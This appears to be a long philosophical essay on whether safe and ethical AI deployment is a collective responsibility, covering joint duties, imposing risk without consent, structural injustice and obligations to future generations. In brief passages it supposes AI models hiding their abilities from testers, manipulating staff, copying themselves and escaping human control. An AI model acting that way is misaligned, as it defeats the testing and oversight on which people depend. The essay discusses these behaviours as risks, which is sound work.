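# Safe and ethical AI as a collective responsibility: the moral and societal arguments

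## What it means to call AI safety a collective responsibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help employers sort job applications, doctors diagnose patients and farmers spot pests. The same technology can discriminate against applicants, expose private data or help an attacker write malicious code. Many writers hold that preventing such harm is a collective responsibility, meaning that the duty falls on many parties, not only on the companies that build the systems. How much each party must do depends on what "collective" means, but people who use the word rarely define it.

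In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, which the United Nations University published in October 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that governments, researchers, businesses, civil society, workers and local communities should all help to set priorities for AI and judge its risks. He opens with volunteers who replant coral off Okinawa, whom he takes as a sign that solutions often begin with the people closest to a problem. At present, a handful of companies and governments have much of the influence over AI, while its consequences reach the whole world. Marwala has three worries about this. First, when an algorithm wrongly denies someone a job, it is often unclear who must answer for it. Second, AI consumes a great deal of electricity, water and minerals, and the communities that gain least may carry much of the burden. He cites an International Energy Agency projection that data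 centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, though that figure covers all their work and not AI alone. Third, countries that depend on foreign computing power and foreign models have little real choice about the technology.

Most of this is an argument about who deserves a say. The title makes a different claim, about who has a duty, which does not follow from the first. A village whose water a data centre uses up clearly deserves a hearing, but it may have no duty to make AI safe. In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) connect the two in the opposite direction, arguing that whoever gives a person responsibility for something must also accept that the person has some influence over it. Marwala names the people who should be included in the discussion, which leaves open what each of them owes.

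### Three things "everyone" can mean

The simplest reading is that each person has the same duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out the work of Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who imagined a group of people who all drink too much and drive home. They share a fault, although only the unlucky driver who hits someone is guilty of the injury. Each of them breaks a duty he could have kept whatever the others did. Some duties about AI are like this, such as the duty not to make a fake sexual image of a classmate. Persson and Hedlund ask whether consumers also have a duty to avoid applications that sell their data to questionable businesses. If this is what "everyone's responsibility" means, it is probably true but limited, because a company could still release a system it cannot control even if every user behaved perfectly.

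A shared duty is a single task that several people owe together, though what each has to do can differ. Anne Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013) describes five strangers who see a car crash. The driver will die without immediate help, and none of the five could save him alone. Two of them secure the road, another calls the police and an ambulance, and the other two pull the driver out and give first aid.

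Recent writing on AI mostly describes something like this, with responsibility divided very unequally. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives national governments the primary responsibility for leading and regulating. It gives research institutions the role of independent evaluation, and civil society and the public the role of guarding values and keeping watch. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks, and assigned the highest responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, meaning governments,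 regulators and standards bodies.

Saeri and colleagues' survey defined responsibility by combining three things: who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A high score for developers may therefore reflect their power as much as their duty. A survey of experts also cannot settle a moral question, but this one does show that specialists divide the responsibility very unequally when asked to do so.

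The remaining possibility is that an organised body, such as a company or a state, has a duty of its own. Peter French, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, distinguishes organisations from loose collections of people. A corporation has a procedure for making decisions, which a crowd at the scene of an accident lacks, and it remains the same corporation as its members come and go. If an AI company promises to test every model before release, it still owes those tests after everyone who made the promise has left. This responsibility is collective because a group holds it, not because everyone shares it. Philosophers dispute whether a company can literally have a duty. Persson and Hedlund think that in a deep sense it most probably cannot, but that it is practical to speak as if it could.

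These readings can all be true at once. A company can have its own duty, which is also its part of a duty it shares with rivals and regulators, while its engineers and customers have ordinary personal duties too. Problems arise when someone confuses one reading with another. A company that calls safety "everyone's job" may mean, correctly, that it cannot do the whole job alone. It may also be suggesting that its own part is no larger than a customer's, which is a much stronger claim and needs a separate defence.

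### Duty, blame and the law

"Responsibility", like "collective", can mean more than one thing. *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025) defines forward-looking responsibility as the obligation to see to it that a certain state of affairs comes about. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for what has already happened.

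Software that ranks job applicants might mark down women who have taken maternity leave. Before release, its developer has a forward-looking responsibility to test for such patterns and remove them. Once several hundred women have missed out on interviews because of the software, there is also a backward-looking question of who must answer for it. Those who could be responsible include the developer who trained it on old hiring records, the employer who bought it without asking how it worked, and the manager who followed its ranking without checking it.

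Whoever caused a problem is often, but not always, the one who must fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) warns against moving straight from cause to remedy, and cites Robert Goodin's point that the agent who caused a harm may not be the one who can now repair it. Suppose a small firm publishes a dangerous AI model for anyone to download and then goes bankrupt. The firm may well be to blame, but any duty to limit the damage now has to fall on somebody else, perhaps the companies that host the files or a government that had no part in the release.

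Forward-looking responsibility is also easier to ascribe to groups. Blame traditionally requires a bad intention or some other fault, and critics doubt that groups have minds that can form intentions. A duty to act requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must be able to do something in the world and to take charge of making it happen, and it may decide how to do it. The case for collective responsibility is therefore strongest when it concerns what people should do from now on, and the argument below uses "responsibility" in that sense.

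Moral and legal responsibility can also differ. If the maker of the hiring software sells it in a country with no law against such discrimination, the maker breaks no rule there but still treats the applicants unjustly. Conversely, a hospital might be legally responsible for harm from a diagnostic system without being to blame, if the law makes it compensate the patient however careful it was. The central argument is moral. Whether a law should enforce its conclusion is a separate question, because a law can be clumsy or unenforceable even when the duty behind it is real.

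### What "safe" and "ethical" cover

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether a company releases it to the public or runs it only internally. It can lead to many kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about 24 categories of risk. Some are familiar, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. Others include mass unemployment, environmental damage, the concentration of power, and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The most extreme is loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop it.

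Writers have tended to discuss the familiar harms as "AI ethics" and loss of control as "AI safety", and the people working on each have sometimes been at odds. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023, revised September 2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace one public clash to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but other researchers working to reduce the harms of AI attacked it because they thought it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

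The safety and ethics camps disagree about probability, values, and where money and attention should go. According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety side expects that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while the ethics side thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if not zero. The safety side mainly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to those who are already worst off. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws funds and regulators away from present injustice. Safety researchers reply that working only on present harms is futile if catastrophe is a real possibility.

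These differences don't make the two concerns incompatible, and the labels make the gap look wider than it is. Biased police software is a safety issue for someone wrongly arrested because of it, and what the living owe to future people is an old question in ethics. Bristow and colleagues also find a good deal of common ground, including support for many of the same policies and the belief that competitive pressure is one cause of the problem. The Delphi panel saw serious risks of both kinds. Even in a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, it estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years from dangerous capabilities, and likewise from inequality and unemployment. "Safe and ethical deployment" will therefore cover the whole range of concerns here. Readers who reject one end of that range can still ask whether the argument holds for the other.

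### The central argument

Neither Marwala nor Saeri and colleagues set out a step-by-step argument for shared duties. The reconstruction below attempts to state the strongest version of what people seem to mean when they call AI safety a collective responsibility.

(1) Unsafe or unethical deployment of AI would seriously wrong people who are alive now or who will live later.

(2) Those who can prevent such wrongs at reasonable cost ought to do so.

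(3) No single agent can prevent them, but several together can.

(4) When only several agents together can prevent such a wrong, they share the duty to prevent it, and each owes a part.

Therefore the agents who together can prevent unsafe or unethical deployment share a duty to prevent it, and each of them owes a part.

Premise (4) matters more than it may appear to. Suppose someone accepts the first three premises and also holds, as most philosophers do, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. One company can test its own models, but it cannot stop a rival from releasing an untested one. A government can regulate the firms within its borders but has much less control over others. If no agent can prevent the wrong alone, then no agent has a duty to prevent it, and the people at risk have no complaint against anyone. Schwenkenbecher's five strangers could each make the same excuse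 while the driver bleeds to death. She finds the conclusion that nobody has a duty unsatisfying and counterintuitive, and argues that the strangers have the duty together because they can meet it together. The later *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) adds that this joint obligation gives rise to a distinct obligation on each member to contribute.

The conclusion also does not settle how large anyone's part should be. There are rival principles for deciding this, and Persson and Hedlund compare effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. The conclusion applies to the agents who together can prevent the wrong, and they may be a much smaller group than everyone.

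Each premise has opponents. The ethics camp, as Bristow and colleagues portray it, denies premise (1) for loss of control but insists on it for discrimination and other present harms. The Delphi panel's estimates count against that denial. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities over five years at 21.5% if developers and governments carry on as they are. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Saeri and colleagues say that such numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their threshold for catastrophe can be met by more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or other criteria, so a sufficiently expensive accident would count even if nobody died. The category is also much broader than loss of control because it includes deliberate misuse by people.

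Some libertarians deny premise (2) because they accept a duty not to harm others but no general duty to protect them from third parties. This objection does more to excuse bystanders than developers, because the duty not to harm already applies to a company that releases a dangerous system.

Premise (3) faces two objections. People who regard safety as an engineering problem may think that one capable laboratory could solve it alone, in which case the responsibility would not need to be shared. Others suspect that competition between firms and states has already put the outcome beyond the control of any group, however large, so they reject the claim that several actors together can prevent the harm.

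On premise (4), the philosophers H. D. Lewis and Jan Narveson hold that only individuals can bear moral responsibility in the full sense. However, they are arguing against group guilt, whereas a joint duty in Schwenkenbecher's sense belongs to individuals, who hold it together. A more direct alternative to joint duties is the view that each person has only an individual duty to cooperate. Schwenkenbecher (2014) argues against this view in *The limits of joint duties*.

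Her own account limits who can share a duty, which counts against saying that "everyone" is responsible. People can act jointly only if they share a goal and believe that the others will do their share. In her view, five million citizens who each happen to cut their energy use are not acting jointly, but they would be if they did so as members of one campaign. Humanity as a whole does not meet the condition, so she concludes that all humans together cannot have a duty to stop climate change or end poverty. The same reasoning would apply to making AI safe. She thinks such duties are rare even among smaller unorganised groups. AI developers, regulators and standards bodies are better placed to act jointly because there are fewer of them, they know of one another, and they employ staff to negotiate.

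## What is owed to people alive now

Two arguments support premises (1) and (2), that unsafe deployment wrongs people and that there is a duty to prevent this. The first is that it is wrong for AI developers to impose risk on people who never agreed to it. The second, from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, concerns ordinary injustice, which many people unintentionally help to sustain.

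### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares a taxi driver's offer to jump a lifting canal bridge with the decision that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then faced about releasing a new model, GPT-5. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try the jump, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström sees three main differences, and he thinks all of them give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has: nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

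The size of the stakes doesn't point so clearly in that direction. A powerful AI system could do far more good than saving a family five minutes, and a defender of the release will say that this is why the risk is worth taking. A careful version of the argument has to leave room for that reply:

(a) Releasing a highly capable AI system exposes people to some risk of death or other serious harm.

(b) Exposing people to such a risk wrongs them unless they have agreed to it or the developer can justify it to them.

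(c) Most of the people at risk have not agreed, and developers have not given them an adequate justification.

Therefore releasing the system wrongs those people.

The conclusion holds even if no harm occurs. Humanity has survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but passengers whose driver jumped the gap without asking them could complain even after a safe landing. Häggström compares this to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, though the report on their work still described further study as highly desirable. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead with the test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it likewise judged in its technical report that the model was "probably"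 not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research.

In medicine, a patient asked for informed consent can refuse. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that this kind of consent does not carry over to large engineering projects. No such project would go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, but without one they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then misleading to speak of informed consent.

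Hansson had earlier proposed a different test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes in a country with decent traffic laws, because most people who could die in a crash also depend on the roads. Advanced AI does much worse. A subsistence farmer who never uses a chatbot would die in a global catastrophe along with the shareholders of the company that caused it, but benefits far less from the technology and has no influence over the rules.

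Häggström's own answer is collective democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and he says that neither condition is met. Even a perfect election would not secure everyone's consent, because American voters cannot consent on behalf of Indonesians.

Häggström also finds the developers' justification weak. Their leaders can't claim to be unaware of the danger, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023, and Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before release, and he doubts that their present tests can show it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. Testing also requires giving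 staff access to the model, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

Häggström does not ask for proof of zero risk, though this standard is strict and someone could object that no important technology has ever met it. He would not object to a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, which he says is far below the risk of death anyone accepts by crossing a street. The difficult cases involve much higher probabilities.

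### Three verdicts on a 1% risk

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Häggström thinks the risk from current AI development is a double-digit percentage, while others would put it far lower. At 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, yet each person faces a risk of only 1 in 100, about what some patients accept for a serious operation. Both figures describe the same gamble, but neither is a possible outcome, because either everyone dies or nobody does.

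For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, a large enough benefit can outweigh even the 80 million. If there is also a 99% chance that the system leads to medical advances that save 100 million lives, the expected gain is 99 million lives, and releasing the system looks better than never building it.

But the developer could also wait. Imagine that two more years of safety work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 8 million, so waiting would save 72 million expected lives. To justify the hurry, the medical advances would have to save roughly 36 million lives in each of those two years, which is more than half of all the deaths in the world. A utilitarian can therefore accept a terrible risk in principle, but should rarely accept one that patience would remove. (All of this leaves out people not yet born, who would raise the stakes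 much further.)

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Aaronson calls this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At 1%, it would take 69. The risks may not be independent, since one model's good behavior is some evidence that similar models are safe, but later models are also likely to be more capable and so more dangerous. Either way, the 2% covers all AI development, so one company cannot use all of it and then do so again the next year.

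A rights theorist begins with each person's right not to be killed, and usually adds some right against being put in danger of it. The second right must apply only above some threshold of risk, or nobody could drive a car. A 1 in 100 chance of death is above any plausible threshold. A surgeon may offer an operation with those odds to a willing patient, but may not perform it on an unwilling one, even if the patient would probably benefit. Large benefits to other people don't change this, though some rights theorists allow people to override rights to avert an even greater disaster. Aaronson's reason for taking the risk is that it could avert such a disaster, so these theorists would have to ask whether the other threats are as bad as he thinks.

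A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits the release. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, retell an example from T. M. Scanlon, who developed this approach. Jones has had an accident in the transmission room of a television station, and someone can spare him an hour of excruciating pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Many fans would miss part of the game, but no single fan would lose anything comparable, so intuitively someone should help him. This is controversial, as Himmelreich and Lim point out, and some people think the pleasure of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain.

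If Scanlon is right, the decision depends on the strongest complaint that any one person has, and neither the total of 80 million expected deaths nor the total benefit counts. A healthy twenty-year-old who would gain only better software can reasonably refuse a 1 in 100 chance of death. But a patient with a fatal illness that the system would probably cure can object to withholding it, and near-certain death seems to be grounds for a stronger complaint than a 1% chance of death. A contractualist who discounts complaints by the probability of the harm might therefore have to permit the release. Another might reply that people can reasonably reject any principle that lets a private company make this choice for the whole world, whatever the company chooses.

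All three theories imply that it is wrong to impose a 1% risk for modest gains. Their verdicts differ when the gains are huge, and the contractualist's verdict is less secure than it first seems. The argument from risk is strongest against a developer who could get most of the benefit more safely, or who has not tried to justify the risk to the people who bear it.

### Responsibility without blame

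Young's argument applies even where nobody is risking anyone's life. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) calls an injustice structural when institutions and everyday practices combine to keep large groups of people under threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or plenty. Most of the people involved are only pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. She argues that anyone who pursues their aims through a shared system expects fair treatment from the others in it, and those others can make the same claim in return. So everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they are to blame.

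Her main example is the clothing industry. Workers as young as 13 sew for 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often without ventilation or clean drinking water. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and an order could pass through an importer, an exporter, a contractor and a subcontractor before it reached the workers. The factory owner says competitors will undercut him if he pays more, the retailer does not own the factory, and the customer intended only to buy a shirt.

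The liability model, as Young calls it, comes from legal reasoning about fault. It assigns responsibility to the agent who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Singling out that agent implies that others are not responsible. The model also treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and it mostly concerns past events, such as a robbery or an oil spill.

In her social connection model, Young questions the conditions usually treated as normal. If a court convicts a manager whose hired thugs beat up workers, there is still pressure for low prices, and there are still unemployed people who will take any job. Young wants the court to convict him, but she argues that the brands and their customers still have a responsibility, which is forward-looking and carries no blame. They have it even if they and the workers live in different countries, because in her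 view duties of justice follow the connections between people and do not stop at state borders.

Himmelreich and Lim apply this to an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It passed over Black patients more often than white patients whose health was no better. The algorithm predicted medical costs accurately, and its designers assumed that costs were a good measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several reasons, including the stereotypes that doctors absorb, the distance from Black neighbourhoods to medical facilities, and Black Americans' lower trust in the medical system. No one person created these conditions, and an engineer could have built the algorithm without ill will.

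They explain how someone can owe a remedy without being at fault by imagining a person who accidentally spills water on a friend's laptop. The person isn't to blame but should still pay for the repair. The comparison is limited because everyone can see who spilled the water. In Young's cases, it is usually impossible to tell which person's action caused which part of the harm, so the duty has to rest on taking part in the process.

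*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) describes how injustice enters at each stage of building and using a medical AI system. Funding influences which diseases developers work on. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research money per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Most of the medical data that developers use comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. Rich hospitals can afford to use the finished system to assist their doctors, while poor ones may have to use it in place of a doctor.

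Lin and Chen argue that the liability model is hard to apply to AI bias. It requires that the responsible person had enough control over the result and knew what they were doing. But so many people and technologies contribute to an AI system that perhaps no one had enough control, and even the engineers often cannot fully explain what the system does. Lin and Chen therefore turn to Young, and conclude that nearly everyone who takes part in the social structure shares responsibility for AI bias, including chief executives, engineers, governments and ordinary people. They do not think everyone owes the same, and Young offers grounds for unequal shares. They also think people can meet this responsibility only by acting together.

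A technical repair may also leave the injustice in place. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology giant has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm, which now satisfies a mathematical standard of fairness, and receives the maximum amount. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but Mandy still cannot afford the rent and will probably sink into debt. Kasirzadeh argues that the company, its designers and its other employees have a forward-looking responsibility for both the algorithm and the conditions that made her need the loan.

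The story illustrates her point about fairness very well, but it is a less convincing example of blameless contribution, because the company is powerful, profits from what is happening, and issued a misleading press release. Some readers will say the company is simply at fault. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a similar worry about the Iraq war, that Young's model plays down the guilt of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush. An AI company could exploit this by describing a product it never tested as a problem of "society". Young would reply that her model supplements liability and does not replace it. A company that skipped an obvious test is to blame for that and also shares the wider responsibility.

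The breadth of this responsibility is harder to defend. Lin and Chen include people who merely use services that rely on AI, or who passively let others decide. On that basis, a Black patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over shares responsibility for the algorithm because she uses the hospital. Lin and Chen would say that she can contribute her experience to the reform effort, but using the hospital is an odd reason for her to owe that contribution. Young's reasoning is more persuasive for people who have some influence over how a system works or who profit from it. This is still a large group, including hospital managers, investors and government purchasers, none of whom the argument from risk singles out. Young's reasoning gives them a reason to act that does not depend on a general duty to rescue strangers.

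### If AI is a normal technology

Many people think talk of catastrophe exaggerates the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and to remain a tool that people can control.

Häggström's case for catastrophe rests on three claims: that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, that people could build one fairly soon, and that unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may follow different goals at our expense. He admits that the timing is much more open to reasonable debate than the possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the timing and also doubt that greater capability would bring loss of control.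 If they are right, step (a) of the argument from risk is false for extinction, and the calculation of 80 million expected deaths no longer applies.

Doubting that AI will kill everyone is not quite enough to justify setting the risk aside. Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't regard this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads to well-known paradoxes. But someone who thinks the normal-technology view is only 90% likely to be right gives it a 10% chance of being wrong, which is not a tiny probability.

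Even if AI causes only ordinary harms, Young's argument holds in full, because it does not depend on catastrophe, and the hospital algorithm did harm without being superintelligent. The argument from risk holds in a weaker form. The algorithm fails Hansson's test because a system that repeatedly passes over one group does not work to that group's advantage, and patients did not agree to let it rank them. If AI is a normal technology like electricity or cars, its makers are still responsible for its safety, just as makers of those technologies may not sell dangerous wiring or faulty brakes.

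The objection does remove much of the urgency and some of the strictness. A hospital can often find an unfair algorithm, correct it and compensate the patients, but nobody can compensate anyone for extinction. So if AI is a normal technology, there is less reason to demand that developers prove their systems safe before every release, and more reason to rely on monitoring, courts and gradual correction. Hospitals and employers that use the systems also become more important relative to the few companies that build the largest models.

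### The papal appeal to the common good

Leo XIV (2026) makes a religious case for shared responsibility in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, on AI. The letter, published in May 2026, is addressed to Catholics and "all men and women of goodwill." He begins from the equal dignity of every person, which in Catholic teaching comes from God and does not depend on how capable or productive someone is. From this he derives a duty to pursue the common good, which he defines, following the Second Vatican Council, as the social conditions that allow people and groups to reach their fulfilment. He adds that the common good is more than a sum of individual benefits and that people can achieve and protect it only together.

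This separates Leo XIV from utilitarians. An AI system might raise total welfare and still damage the common good, for example by shutting the poor out of its benefits. He says that algorithms, data and digital platforms now belong among the goods that God intended for everyone, and that leaving them in the hands of a few creates a new imbalance. He does not reject private property but holds that it is always subordinate to this purpose.

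Leo XIV also applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local communities can do for themselves. The higher authority is usually the state, but he argues that in the digital world it is the large technology companies, many of which have more resources than governments. He asks for independent checks on them, openness about their algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to challenge decisions. Readers who don't share his faith can still accept these demands, because Young's model and the argument from risk also support them. His claim that dignity comes from God will not persuade those readers, though he needs it to explain why the demands are binding.

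Leo XIV compares shared responsibility to the rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem in the Book of Nehemiah, where each family repairs its own section. He writes that scientists, business people, workers, teachers, legislators and religious communities all have a section today, and that nobody is too weak to contribute. This matches the shared duty in premise (4). In the Bible, however, Nehemiah assigns the sections and coordinates the work, and nobody has that authority over AI. Leo XIV leaves part of that job to states and transnational institutions, which he calls on to provide fair rules and effective safeguards.

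## What is owed to future generations

Premise (1) covers people who will live later as well as people alive now. There may be vastly more of them than of us, so including them could raise the stakes enormously. But they cannot consent to a risk or complain about it, and our actions partly determine which of them will exist. The arguments about people alive now therefore don't automatically apply to them.

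### How AI could bind people not yet born

The most obvious danger is that AI prevents future generations from existing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the ways this might happen into malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future systems, put the chance of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%.

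Humanity could also survive but be left with institutions or values that later people cannot change, which writers on the subject call lock-in. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and on rulers who eventually died. AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials and preserve the same goals indefinitely. Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. If a country's courts, schools and welfare offices all come to depend on systems that embody the values of 2026, replacing them may cost more than any later parliament will pay. A British government with such technology in 1826 might have made colonial slavery permanent, seven years before Parliament voted to abolish it.

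### Three grounds for a duty

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made traditional ethics inadequate. Earlier moralists could assume that human life would continue whatever anyone did, so they wrote mostly about how people should treat their contemporaries. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a new rule that people should act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. He modeled this responsibility on a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who can offer nothing in return. He also held that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity, and that when so much is at stake, a bad forecast should count for more than a good one.

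Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence is hard to apply literally. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also threaten humanity, and advanced AI might help to prevent them, so refusing to build it carries some risk of extinction too. The rule works better against someone who would risk humanity for profit or convenience.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. Toby Ord defends it in *The Precipice* (2020), as do Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that people born later matter no less than people alive today, that there could be an immense number of them, and that some present choices will affect whether they exist and how their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people face today.

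In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He thought they would require each generation to save enough to establish just institutions and pass them on, but would not require it to make its descendants ever richer. A company that deploys an AI system no later legislature can switch off would break this agreement, even if the system made everyone wealthy. Rawls's approach is less helpful about extinction because it assumes there will be later generations.

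### Counting future lives

The earlier example illustrates the longtermist argument. In it, waiting two years for more safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, which saves 72 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive now. If humanity avoids this catastrophe and 100 million people are then born every year for a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts, there will be 100 trillion future people. Waiting raises their chance of existing by 0.9 percentage points, so it adds 900 billion expected lives, more than 12,000 times the gain for people alive now.

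This calculation gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Economists often apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit for every year that it lies ahead. With 100 million births a year, the expected future lives gained by waiting are approximately:

| Annual discount rate | If humanity lasts 1,000 years | If humanity lasts 1 million years |
|---|---:|---:|
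| 0% | 900 million | 900 billion |
| 0.1% | 570 million | 900 million |
| 1% | 90 million | 90 million |
| 3% | 30 million | 30 million |

Without discounting, the result depends almost entirely on how long humanity lasts. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million, because everyone born after the first few centuries counts for almost nothing. At 3%, future people add less than half as much as living people do to the case for waiting.

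Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it and because later generations will probably be richer. Neither reason shows that a later death is less bad. If we discounted deaths at 3% a year, one death today would outweigh two million deaths 500 years from now, which is very hard to defend.

A better reason to reduce the total is that humanity may not last a million years anyway. A constant 0.1% chance each year that something else destroys humanity has the same effect on the sum as a discount rate of 0.1%. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, from all sources, at 1 in 6. If extinction were that likely in every century, humanity would last about 550 years on average, and waiting would add around 500 million future lives rather than 900 billion. Ord hopes that humanity will get through a dangerous period and become much safer. The very large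 totals depend on that happening, as well as on the number of people who could exist.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even if the large totals are correct, they lead to strange conclusions. With 100 trillion lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 expected lives. So a donor who could certainly save 1,000 people from malaria should apparently instead fund a project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. If humanity might settle other planets, the number of lives grows and the probability can shrink further, until a project that is almost certain to fail outweighs any ordinary good. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill take the objection seriously but doubt that the probabilities of reducing AI risk are small enough for it to apply.

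One response is to give up maximising expected value. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* considers risk-weighted expected value, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. This may not favour survival, because a long and miserable future would be worse than extinction. Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But if a thousand companies each ignored a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, together they would impose a risk of about one in a thousand.

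The objection is therefore stronger against a lone donor than against developers and governments acting together. A group that can cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% isn't acting on a tiny probability of success, even if each member contributes only a tiny part of the reduction.

### A wrong without a victim

A New Statesman contributor (2020) remarks that it is surprisingly hard to explain what would be wrong with leaving a burning, exhausted world to our successors. Part of the difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

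Suppose that in 2027 a government can hand the running of its courts, police and benefits to an AI system that nobody can later replace. The country will be richer for several decades, after which its citizens will live under rules they can't amend. If the government waits ten years, it can use a system that later parliaments can change. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After a century or so, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.

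Amina is born in 2140. She can't vote to change the system or get a mistaken decision about her overturned, but she has friends and interesting work, and her life is well worth living. If the government had waited, she would never have existed, so its decision has not made her worse off. The same is true of everyone else her age. It seems to follow that nobody in 2140 has a complaint.

Parfit still objected to such a choice. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This explains why the government should wait, even if we cannot identify anyone it would harm by not waiting. Parfit never found a principle that satisfied him for choices that also change how many people exist.

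Another reply is that Amina has a right to some say over the rules she lives under, which the government can violate even though she is glad to be alive. A child born into slavery has a complaint against the slave system, even though the child's parents might never have met without it. A sceptic will object that Amina could never have had a say, because her only alternative was not to exist. Still, the government knew that whoever was born would have no say, and chose to create that situation when a better one was available.

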